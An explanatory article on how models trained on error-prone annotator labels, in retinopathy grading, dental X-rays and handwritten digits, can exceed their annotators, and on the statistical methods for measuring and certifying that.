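# Learning from annotators less accurate than the model in medicine and games

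## What does it mean for a model to be more accurate than its annotators?

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples that come with answers. Each answer is a label, such as a disease grade for an image or a good move for a chess position, and an annotator is the person or program that supplies it. Annotators of medical images are mostly doctors, who often disagree. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) reports how often they do so when grading diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, which can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph again later matched their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

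These figures set an upper limit on the doctors' average accuracy. If every photograph has one correct grade, at least one doctor is wrong whenever two disagree. They disagreed 44.6% of the time, so the average doctor was wrong on at least 22.3% of gradings. The true error rate could be much higher, because two doctors who agree may both be wrong.

Guan and colleagues trained a neural network on 126,522 photographs with grades of this kind. They say that such a network can be more accurate than the doctors, even though it learns only from their grades, if the doctors' errors are random, because random errors largely cancel over many images. Errors that the doctors share do not cancel in this way. In either case, showing that a model is more accurate than the doctors requires a standard to check both against.

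### Measuring accuracy

A model's accuracy is measured against a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a model or a doctor. Guan and colleagues set the standard for their 3,547 test photographs by adjudication, in which three retina specialists discussed every disagreement until they settled on one grade. Because specialists can still settle on the wrong grade, current reporting guidance favours "reference standard" over the older term "ground truth", as Olayinka (2026) notes in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*.

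Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the grader clears. In a Google study, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues' *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), one retina specialist flagged 74.6% of the images with moderate or worse retinopathy and cleared 99.1% of the others. A model usually produces a score instead of a yes or no, and its developers choose the threshold above which a score counts as disease. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

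The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Krause and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, so it scored the diseased image higher in about 986 of every 1,000 such pairs.

Kappa measures agreement between two graders after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

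kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) cites two specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays for inflammation around the root tips and agreed on 78% of teeth. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the teeth, so their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56. For scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

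### Independent and shared errors

If an ophthalmologist clicks "severe" when they mean "moderate", the error is independent of other doctors' errors. The photograph didn't cause the mistake, so colleagues grading the same photograph are no more likely to make it, and their grades tend to correct it. If three doctors each get a yes-or-no question wrong on 20% of images, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on only 10.4%.

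When annotators share an error, they make it on the same cases and in the same direction, so a majority vote doesn't remove it. For example, annotators can easily miss microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the small vessels of the retina that are the only sign of mild retinopathy on the international scale. In a study by Krause and colleagues, three specialists graded 125 test images as "mild" after discussion, but their majority vote before discussion had put 58 of these at "no disease". Adding the votes of three ophthalmologists raised that number to 65, since the ophthalmologists overlooked much the same thing.

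Sometimes the error comes from the image itself. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that when a dental X-ray does not show a lesion in the jawbone, the human reader and the model both miss it. In other cases the sign is visible, but readers miss it because they are attending to something else. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 had looked straight at it.

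### Two limits under one name

The term "label-noise ceiling" covers two limits. The first is on learning, since a model trained on faulty labels may pick up their faults. The second is on testing, since a faulty reference standard can hide how good a model is, regardless of how it learned. A model may therefore be more accurate than its annotators without anyone being able to tell.

Some arithmetic shows how the testing limit works. Take a yes-or-no question, a model that is right on a fraction *a* of cases, and a reference standard that is right on a fraction *r*, with independent errors. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

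measured accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) = (1 − *r*) + (2*r* − 1)*a*

If the reference standard is right 90% of the time, a perfect model scores 90%, and a true gap of five points between two models shrinks to four. If the reference standard is right 60% of the time, the same gap shrinks to one point. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent of the reference standard's errors. A model that copied every error in the 90% reference standard would score 100% and outrank the perfect model.

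*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that evaluators assume the reference is right and count every disagreement as the new test's error. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* notes that this problem is worst when the new test is much better than the old one. Measured sensitivity is too low when the model's errors are independent of its readers' errors, and too high when the model imitates its readers. Alkhattab and Bokhary add that scores against the readers' own labels cannot show which has happened. They describe one family of dental software that reached 92.3% sensitivity when the reference was two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when it was a CT scan read by specialists who had not seen the software's output. The two studies also differed in size, patients and other respects, so the gap illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

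Krause and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference standard on test scores more cleanly. They trained versions of their retinopathy model on images of increasing resolution and scored each version twice, once against the majority vote of three specialists and once against the grades those specialists reached by adjudication. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution improved the AUC by less than 1% against the majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. The likely explanation is microaneurysms, each of which may fill a pixel or less in an image 299 pixels wide and nearly seven pixels in an image 779 wide. A model that detects more of them scores higher only if the reference standard includes them.

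Unreliable labels can even reverse a ranking. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three radiologists with four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on chest X-rays labelled by five other radiologists. It scored them by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right. When spotting medical devices in the chest, the three radiologists scored 0.98 on images where the labellers were unanimous, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On images where the labellers split three to two, the radiologists dropped to 0.72, below the models, which stayed near 0.76.

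Elangovan and colleagues explain the drop using the example of a biased coin. When labellers split three to two on an image, a doctor who judges as they do will match the majority 60% of the time, and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it on 80 or more of 100 such images. Good and poor doctors get similar scores on these images, so a model's lead over the doctors there is weak evidence of skill.

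### More accurate than whom?

"Better than the doctors" can mean better than the average annotator, the best annotator, the joint answer of a panel, or doctors whose labels were not used in training. The results of Krause and colleagues for 1,813 test photographs show how much the conclusion depends on which comparison is used. Sensitivity and specificity here are for moderate or worse disease, and kappa is weighted, measured against the adjudicated grades.

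| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Majority vote of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |
| Three retina specialists, individually | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Majority vote of the specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Model | 97.1% | 92.3% | 0.84 |

The model's kappa was slightly higher than the average ophthalmologist's (0.82) and level with the best one's. It was lower than that of the ophthalmologists' majority vote and much lower than the best specialist's. The model had the highest sensitivity of all, including the panels, but the lowest specificity. Krause and colleagues had deliberately chosen a low threshold to suit a screening tool, so reporting sensitivity alone would have been badly misleading. The comparison also favours the specialists, because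 their grades went into the reference standard.

The table shows the model outperforming a few well-qualified doctors, which is a useful result, but it does not show that the model is more accurate than its annotators. The grading centres of EyePACS, a retinal screening service, graded most of the 1.6 million training images, and the table gives no accuracy for those graders.

The difference between surpassing experts and surpassing the source of the labels matters most when the labels did not come from doctors' readings. Suppose a model learns from biopsy results, or from which patients later developed cancer, and then reads scans better than radiologists do. It has surpassed human experts but not the source of its labels, since radiologists supplied none of them. This is evidence that better labels help, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on poor labels can become more accurate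 than they are.

### A won game and a disease grade

In chess and Go, the rules decide who has won. Checkmate ends the game whatever the players think of each other's moves, so a program that regularly beats the people it learned from has shown its superiority without any panel of judges. Self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, depends on the same fact. (A win settles less than it might seem to. It identifies the better player of that game, not which of the winner's moves were good.)

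Retinopathy grades have no fixed standard, because experts define the grading scale and have revised it. The scale dates from a meeting of experts in 1968, according to *The Central Role of Oxidative Stress in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), and later experts condensed a 14-level version into the five stages of the international scale because the longer one was too complex for routine use. Countries also define the grades differently. A table in Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, shows that a retina with a few small haemorrhages counts as moderate disease on the international scale but falls into the lowest disease grade on the Scottish one. The scale may well change again, since *Advancing Toward a World Without Vision Loss From Diabetes*, an account of a 2024 symposium, calls for an updated staging system.

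Even a single scale can leave some cases unclear. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study found that the written definitions did not settle whether some images with many haemorrhages were moderate or severe. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on sharper definitions, which suggests that they had disagreed about where the boundary lay rather than about the condition of the eye. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes a similar argument about blood cancer, where haematologists differ over whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell. On this view, neither side is simply wrong, and a model's 94% score against their labels measures its agreement with a professional standard, not with clinical reality.

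Some questions in diagnosis have factual answers, such as whether a retina contains a haemorrhage or whether a patient loses sight. A model can be right about these when its annotators are wrong. When a grade is a matter of convention, a model can apply the convention more consistently than the doctors do, but it is hard to see what it would mean for the model to be more accurate than all of them.

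Olayinka estimates how often a fixed AI system would agree with a future qualified reader, rather than how often it would be correct. On 1,144 locations in breast-cancer slides, the system agreed with five readers about 55% of the time. Estimates for a future reader ranged from roughly 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions. This measure cannot show that a model is better than its readers, because every disagreement with them lowers its score.

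### How researchers set reference standards in practice

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 eye-imaging AI products that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved. Researchers had tested the products' diagnostic accuracy on 167 datasets. One grader labelled the data in 29 of these, two graders in 43, and three or more in 41, while the number was unspecified for the other 54. Teams settled disagreements by majority vote, by discussion, or by asking a senior clinician to decide. The graders usually looked at the same image as the software, so missing a lesion that the photograph failed to capture would count against neither. Only a few datasets drew on a fuller eye examination or a more extensive set of photographs.

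Some studies with a single grader sought a second opinion only on the images where the software and the grader disagreed. For a yes-or-no question, this can raise the software's score but never lower it, because the second opinion may overturn a mistaken grader, but nobody rechecks the images that both got wrong. In 29 of the 131 studies that Ong and colleagues found, researchers compared the software with human performance without an additional reference standard. If the human's answers are also used as the answer key, the software can at best match the human's score.

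The choice of graders can change a study's conclusion. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. When scored against the labels in the X-rays' public database, the students were 60.4% accurate without the assistant and 65.3% accurate with it, a statistically significant gain. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy against the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the change in the result came from leaving out the indeterminate images, since the gain on those 27 was also not significant against the database's labels. The assistant had apparently helped most on images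 where the panel could not determine the right answer. The panel is not clearly a better authority than the database, since its three members had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale before they discussed the images.

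## How can a model learn right answers from wrong labels?

Whether random label errors cancel is difficult to test on retinal images, because the correct grades are themselves uncertain. Guan and colleagues therefore used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They deliberately added errors to the training labels, trained a network on them, and scored it against the true labels of other images.

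Guan and colleagues gave each training label a fixed chance of changing to one of the other nine digits. They made these changes once, before training began, so a 7 with the label "2" kept that label throughout. Training uses each image many times, so if the labels had changed at random on each pass, the network could have found the right digit by averaging over the labels of a single image. With fixed labels, it can only overcome an error by learning from similar images.

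The network was small, with two convolutional layers (which detect local patterns such as strokes) and a hidden layer of 32 units. It trained on 50,000 images, with another 10,000 used to tune its settings. With correct training labels, it misclassified 1.01% of the 10,000 test images. With half the labels wrong, it misclassified 2.29%. With 80% wrong, it misclassified only 8.23%, so it was right almost 92% of the time after training on labels that were right 20% of the time. Its performance collapsed when the share of wrong labels rose further.

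### Why the most common label is enough

When 80% of labels are wrong at random, 20% of the training images that look like a 7 still have the label "7". The other 80% are spread over the nine wrong digits, so each gets about 8.9%. The right label is therefore more than twice as common as any single wrong one.

A network trained to predict labels does best by matching these frequencies. Shown a new 7, it should give "7" a probability of about 20% and every other digit about 9%. It then answers with the most probable digit, which is the right one. If it picked digits at random in those proportions instead, it would be right only 20% of the time, no better than its labels. (Models that imitate human game moves can gain from a similar step, low-temperature sampling.)

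*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) suggests how this happens during training. A network learns through many small adjustments, each averaged over a batch of examples. Wrong labels push the adjustment in different directions, so their effects roughly cancel, while the effects of right labels add up. Larger batches made the networks more tolerant of errors, which fits this explanation.

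They also tested much noisier labels, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. Some random labels are right by luck, so at that extreme about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected from guessing. A convolutional network still classified 91% of test digits correctly. Unlike Guan and colleagues, they reused the same images with different random labels, which might have made the task easier, but a smaller test with fresh images gave nearly the same results.

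### Where the method breaks

Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability *p*. Among similar images, the right label is more common than the wrong one only if *p* is below 50%. At 50% the labels carry no information about the right answer, and above 50% the network learns to give the wrong answer.

With *K* classes and errors spread evenly, each wrong class gets *p*/(*K* − 1) of the labels. The right label is the most common when

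1 − *p* > *p* / (*K* − 1), which simplifies to *p* < (*K* − 1) / *K*

For ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that below this limit, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, without correcting for the label errors. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which accuracy fell sharply near 50% wrong labels on a two-class problem and near 90% on handwritten digits.

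People's errors are rarely spread so evenly. Someone who misreads a 7 is more likely to see a 1 than an 8. If every misread 7 is labeled 1, the right label has a share of 1 − *p* and the label 1 has a share of *p*, so the limit drops to 50% even with ten classes. Priebe and colleagues changed every wrong label to the next digit up and found that networks tolerated error rates up to about 50%. An error rate of 80%, which lowered the accuracy of Guan and colleagues' network by only a few points, would make almost every answer wrong if all the errors went to one similar digit.

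Rolnick and colleagues tested the cases in between, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and some wrong digits more common than others. The network did about as well as it did with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the labels will do, which depends on how much more frequent the right label is than the most common wrong one.

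### Correcting for errors of a known kind

Training can account for how often annotators confuse each class with each other class, if those rates are known. The noise transition matrix *T* holds these probabilities. Its entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class *i* receives the label *j*, so each row adds up to 1.

For example, imagine annotators who miss 40% of diseased eyes but never flag a healthy one:

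| True state | Label "healthy" | Label "diseased" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Diseased | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In a group of similar photographs where 70% of the eyes are diseased, only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% get the label "diseased". A network that predicts the most common label will call these eyes healthy, even though the annotators are usually right about both kinds of eye. Anyone who knows the matrix can recover the true figure, 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%. In general, if *p* is the list of true class probabilities for an image and *q* is the list of label probabilities, then *q* = *pT*, and so *p* = *qT*⁻¹.

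*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to use *T* in training. In forward correction, the network predicts the true class, and the training program multiplies that prediction by *T* to find which labels the annotators would probably give, then compares the result with the labels they actually gave. The network can therefore fit the faulty labels while its own output stays correct. Backward correction applies the inverse of *T* to the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, so that on average it equals the penalty correct labels would have produced. Patrini and colleagues proved that either method has the same ideal solution as training on correct labels. Forward correction worked better in their experiments.

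Both methods need the matrix *T* to have an inverse. With two classes and 50% random flips, the two rows of *T* are identical and no method can recover the true labels. Above 50%, correction is possible again, because reversing labels that are wrong 80% of the time makes 80% of them correct.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested an extreme case in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replacing every training label with a wrong digit. The network then got 0.5% of test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A score this low requires information about the true digit, which the network had learned to avoid giving as its answer.

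The matrix *T* is usually unknown, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it from clear-cut examples. If an image is unmistakably a 7, any probability the network gives to other labels must reflect annotators' errors, so its predictions for that image supply the row of *T* for sevens. This estimate was the weakest part of their method. They also acknowledge that using a single matrix is only an approximation, because it treats annotators as equally likely to misread a neat 7 and a smudged one.

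### What a noisy label is worth

Even when noisy labels lead to the right answer, a model needs more of them. Guan and colleagues estimate how many more from mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true class. With two equally common classes, a correct label carries one bit. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, each carries

1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

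so roughly 3.6 noisy labels are worth one clean label. The price climbs steeply as the error rate nears 50%. At 40% it takes about 34 noisy labels to match a clean one.

Guan and colleagues calculated that when 80% of digit labels are wrong, each label carries 0.044 nats (another unit of information), compared with 2.3 for a correct label. 60,000 noisy labels should therefore carry as much information as about 1,148 clean ones. In the experiment, about 1,000 clean labels gave a similar test error. The prediction was close, though this is only one comparison, with perfectly random errors. By the same calculation, labels that are always wrong carry about 0.105 nats each, more than twice as much as those wrong 80% of the time, because each one reliably rules out a digit.

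Rolnick and colleagues measured how many more labels a network needs as the share of random labels rises. To read 90% of digits correctly, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The whole training set therefore grew from about 22,000 labels to 510,000. Collecting that many may be practical when labels come free from the web, but hardly when each one takes up a specialist's time.

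### Memorisation and early stopping

A large enough network can also fit the wrong labels by memorising each mislabelled image, but it tends to do this late in training. Almost every batch pushes the network towards the common pattern because that pattern accounts for thousands of labels, while other images do little to reinforce a random error on one image. Once the network predicts the correct labels well, they cause little further adjustment, and the wrong labels begin to dominate the updates. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives these two stages mathematically for a small convolutional network.

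Baygorrea and Gomes tracked this process on handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers and about 670,000 adjustable parameters. With 80% of the labels wrong, the network gave the true digit for 83% of the mislabelled training images after five epochs (passes through the training data), and had memorised the wrong label for at most 3%. Memorisation rose sharply after about ten epochs, and by epoch 200 the network reproduced 96% of the wrong labels.

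| Training labels wrong | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

With noisy labels, accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, far above the accuracy of the labels, then fell almost to that level by the end of training. The final scores are close to what a program would get by copying the label of the most similar training image.

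Early stopping means ending training before the network memorises the wrong labels, and it doesn't require any correct labels. Developers can set aside some images with noisy labels and track how well the network predicts those labels. Memorising the random errors in the training set doesn't help the network predict new ones, so this score peaks at about the same time as true accuracy. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, stopping at the peak on 1,000 such images gave an accuracy at most 2 percentage points below the best reached during training. With 80% of labels wrong, training to the end gave an accuracy 66 points below the best. Guan and colleagues also used early stopping for their retinopathy models.

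Newer results suggest that some large networks do not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 photographs, 1,400 of which showed cars and were randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels. Larger and deeper ones reached their best accuracy after they had memorised all of these labels, and hardly declined afterwards. The pattern was similar when the random labels were on photographs of cats and dogs instead.

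Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that this is possible in a simpler type of model, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. One component of the measure captures the general rule, and another lets the model fit individual examples. If the second is strong enough relative to the first, fitting random labels never makes the model worse. They do not claim to have shown that deep networks work this way. Their main experiment had far fewer wrong labels than the worst cases in Baygorrea and Gomes, so the results do not conflict.

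*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives another example of harmless memorisation, in models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to answer even the mislabelled sums correctly, giving 5485 for this one. Later they memorised the wrong answers, but they still solved new sums almost perfectly.

However, networks do not always fit right labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic with remainders, computing each update from all the training examples instead of a small batch. In the earliest epochs, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones, and the same happened with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu suggest that under this kind of training, each wrong label can influence the updates more than each right one.

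Liu and Lu also found that memorisation can hide a rule without erasing it. Networks trained with 80% wrong labels answered many new problems incorrectly but still represented the correct rule internally as regular waves. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each unit, test accuracy became nearly perfect. This method relied on knowing what the solution should look like. A more general method of separating the rule from the memorised errors recovered much less.

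### Errors that the input predicts

A model can learn right answers from wrong labels only if it cannot predict the errors from the input. Suppose annotators label every 7 with a crossbar as a 2 and get everything else right. If crossed sevens make up 3% of the images, the labels are 97% accurate, far better than those in Guan and colleagues' experiment. But the most common label for a crossed 7 is "2", and a network will learn this as if it were part of the task, so at best it will match the annotators' 97%.

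Zhu and colleagues show that the error that remains however much data is added comes from inputs whose most likely label differs from their most likely true class. On those inputs, no method that learns only from the noisy labels is guaranteed to do better than guessing. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that when there are two classes and error rates can vary freely from one input to the next, the lowest error any method can guarantee is proportional to the average share of wrong labels. Doing better takes some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

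Human errors are not always that harmful. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labels that people had given to small everyday photographs in ten classes. In the noisiest set, 40% of the labels were wrong, yet the classifier was 95.7% accurate. They estimated that the right label was still the most likely one on at least about 96% of images. However, the classifier used visual features that another network had learned without any labels. These features already separated the images into fairly distinct groups, so the noisy labels were needed only to name them.

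Wrong labels are harder to overcome in medicine. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives medical image diagnosis as the standard example of errors that depend on the input, because difficult images are mislabeled more often. In about half of Krause and colleagues' mild cases, the majority vote missed microaneurysms. If a network were trained on votes like these, "no disease" would be the more common label for such eyes. Early stopping would not help, because the network would be learning a consistent pattern that also improved its score on held-out labels from the same doctors. Training on more photographs with the same kind of labels would make it miss microaneurysms more consistently.

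## How can anyone tell that a model has passed its annotators?

Image labelling has no equivalent of checkmate, and scoring a model against more labels from the same annotators does not settle whether it is better than they are. The earlier formula for measured accuracy also gives the rate at which a model and an annotator agree on a yes-or-no task, if their errors are independent and each of them errs equally often on both classes. With the model right on a fraction *a* of cases and the annotator on a fraction *q*:

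agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If an annotator is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a model on 95%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 86% of cases (85.5% where both are right and 0.5% where both are wrong). A model that copied the annotator would agree with it on 100%.

The 86% is more informative when compared with a second annotator's score. A second annotator who is also right 90% of the time would agree with the first on only 82% of cases. If all the errors really are independent, a model that agrees with the first annotator more often than the second annotator does must be more accurate than the second annotator.

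### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

With three raters, the agreements between them are enough to work out how accurate each one is. For each rater, let *m* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The agreement formula then becomes a simple product:

2 × agreement − 1 = *m*₁ × *m*₂

In the example, the two annotators agree 82% of the time, so the product of their *m* values is 0.64. The model agrees with each of them 86% of the time, so the product of its *m* with either of theirs is 0.72. Multiplying the two products that involve the model and dividing by the third cancels the annotators out:

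*m*² = (0.72 × 0.72) / 0.64 = 0.81

The model's *m* is therefore 0.9, and its accuracy is 95%. Nobody had to know a single right answer. (The square root could also be −0.9, for a model that is wrong 95% of the time. The agreements cannot rule this out, so the method has to assume that the raters do better than chance.)

Real raters usually miss disease and raise false alarms at different rates, so each has a sensitivity and a specificity to estimate. Statisticians call the unknown right answer a "latent class", and Hui and Walter published the standard method for diagnostic tests in 1980. Two tests applied to one group of patients give four combinations of results, but only three independent proportions, which are too few to find five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of patients with the disease. A second group adds three more proportions but only one more unknown,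 its disease rate, so there are then six proportions and six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions. The disease rate must differ between the groups, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true disease state.

Such methods are well established in veterinary medicine. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* reports that the OIE, the world animal health organisation, recommends them for validating tests, but that the estimates depend on the statistical model chosen.

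Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, adapted the method to AI. Their two groups are the test cases the model scores high and those it scores low. If two annotators err independently, their labels within a group are correlated only because some cases are truly positive and others are not. Hanada and Futami estimate the annotators' error rates from the strength of that correlation and how often each annotator says "yes" in each group. They then use those rates to check the model's probabilities, for example whether about 80% of the cases it rates as 80% likely are truly positive. They show that collecting more cases, or taking a majority vote of the same few annotators, does not in general remove the bias that label errors cause.

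The correction assumes that, among cases with the same true answer, an annotator's error rate does not vary with the model's score. That is doubtful in medicine, because annotators make more errors on difficult images and a model is probably less certain about those images too.

### When the model has learned the annotators' errors

All these estimates treat agreement as evidence of being right, so shared errors inflate the estimates. Suppose 10% of images show a sign that both annotators always overlook. On the other 90%, each annotator is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each annotator's true accuracy is then 81%, and the two agree on 83.8% of images.

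Now compare two models. The imitator has learned to overlook the same sign but is right about everything else, so it agrees with each annotator on 91% of images. The other model is always right and agrees with each annotator on only 81%. The three-rater formula gives these results:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator | 81% | 91% |
| Imitator | 90% | 99.9% |
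| Perfect model | 100% | 88% |

The formula makes the perfect model look worse than the annotators and the imitator look almost flawless. More data would not help, because these are the formula's exact values with unlimited cases.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) measured this effect in 504,000 simulated data sets. Each data set had four tests, and the first two tended to miss the same diseased patients. A latent-class model that assumed independent errors typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by 9.4 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. It also underestimated the specificity of the other two tests, which shared no errors.

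Standard checks for shared errors performed badly. The most common one looks for pairs of tests that agree more than the fitted model predicts. It flagged the right pair in 12.1% of data sets and the two tests that did not share errors in 64.9%. In about a quarter of the data sets it found nothing wrong, although all of them violated the assumption that errors are independent. An evaluator therefore has to use knowledge of how the labels were produced to judge whether errors are likely to be shared. If a model learned from these annotators, or from others with the same training, shared errors are to be expected.

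### Limits on accuracy instead of estimates

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) calculates the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest the model could have, rather than estimating either exactly. If the model's minimum is above the annotators' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

How often annotators agree limits how accurate they can be, because two people agree at least as often as they are both right. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. So for annotators of similar skill, average accuracy is at most the square root of average agreement. If they agree 82% of the time, for example, their average accuracy is at most about 90.6%.

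The model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the wrong one. In the running example, a single annotator's labels would not be enough to show that the model has passed its annotators, because the model agrees with those labels on 86% of cases, which is below the annotators' maximum accuracy of 90.6%. Three such annotators would be enough, because the model agrees with their majority vote, which is right 97.2% of the time, on 92.5% of cases.

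Xu and colleagues tested the method on pictures whose right answers could be found by counting. Ten online workers named the most common colour in each of 100 pictures of coloured objects, then did the same for shapes. The limits held, and the stronger of two models was provably better than the average worker once the calculation included more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

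They then applied it to language tasks with no independent right answer. In one, the annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their maximum was 87.9%, and SemBERT, a language model from 2020, scored 91.9%, which gave a confidence of 99.99% that it was better than the average annotator. In another, the annotators judged whether sentences were positive or negative. The model StructBERT led by a similar margin (97.1% against 93.9%), but the confidence was only 62% because the test set was smaller.

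That confidence accounts for chance variation in the test sample but not for violations of the condition on the model's errors, and a model that has learned the annotators' shared errors violates that condition. If three annotators had the 10% blind spot described above, the imitator would agree with their majority vote on 97.5% of images. The method would report 97.5% as the model's minimum accuracy, when the model would be right on only 90% of images. The maximum for the annotators' accuracy would still hold, because shared errors can only make it too high. Xu and colleagues found that the condition held in the counting tasks, and they recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible.

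### Reviewing only the disagreements

If true answers are hard to get, it makes sense to get them for the cases where the model and the annotator disagree. In the running example, they disagree on 14% of cases. Only the model is right in 9.5% of all cases and only the annotator in 4.5%, which accounts for the whole five-point gap in accuracy. Every other case adds equally to both scores, because both are right or both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a reliable judge who sees only the disagreements can therefore tell which is better, but not how accurate either one is.

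*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared Google's retinopathy algorithm with 13 graders from Thailand's national eye-screening programme, one from each health region, on 25,326 photographs. The graders were ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians. Retina specialists reviewed a photograph if the grader and the algorithm disagreed and at least one of them saw moderate or worse disease. Where the two agreed, their shared grade was the reference standard, so neither could be marked wrong.

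By this standard, the algorithm detected 96.8% of eyes with moderate or worse disease and the graders 73.4%. The researchers also sent the specialists a random 5% of the photographs on which the two had agreed. The specialists confirmed 96.2% of these shared grades, which sounds reassuring. But most of the photographs showed little or no disease, so even a small share of overturned grades added many missed cases to a fairly small number of diseased eyes. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the sample to estimate the scores that a full review would have given:

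| Moderate or worse disease | Agreed grades accepted | Adjusted for the 5% check |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' sensitivity | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Algorithm's sensitivity | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Graders' specificity | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Algorithm's specificity | 95.6% | 93.4% |

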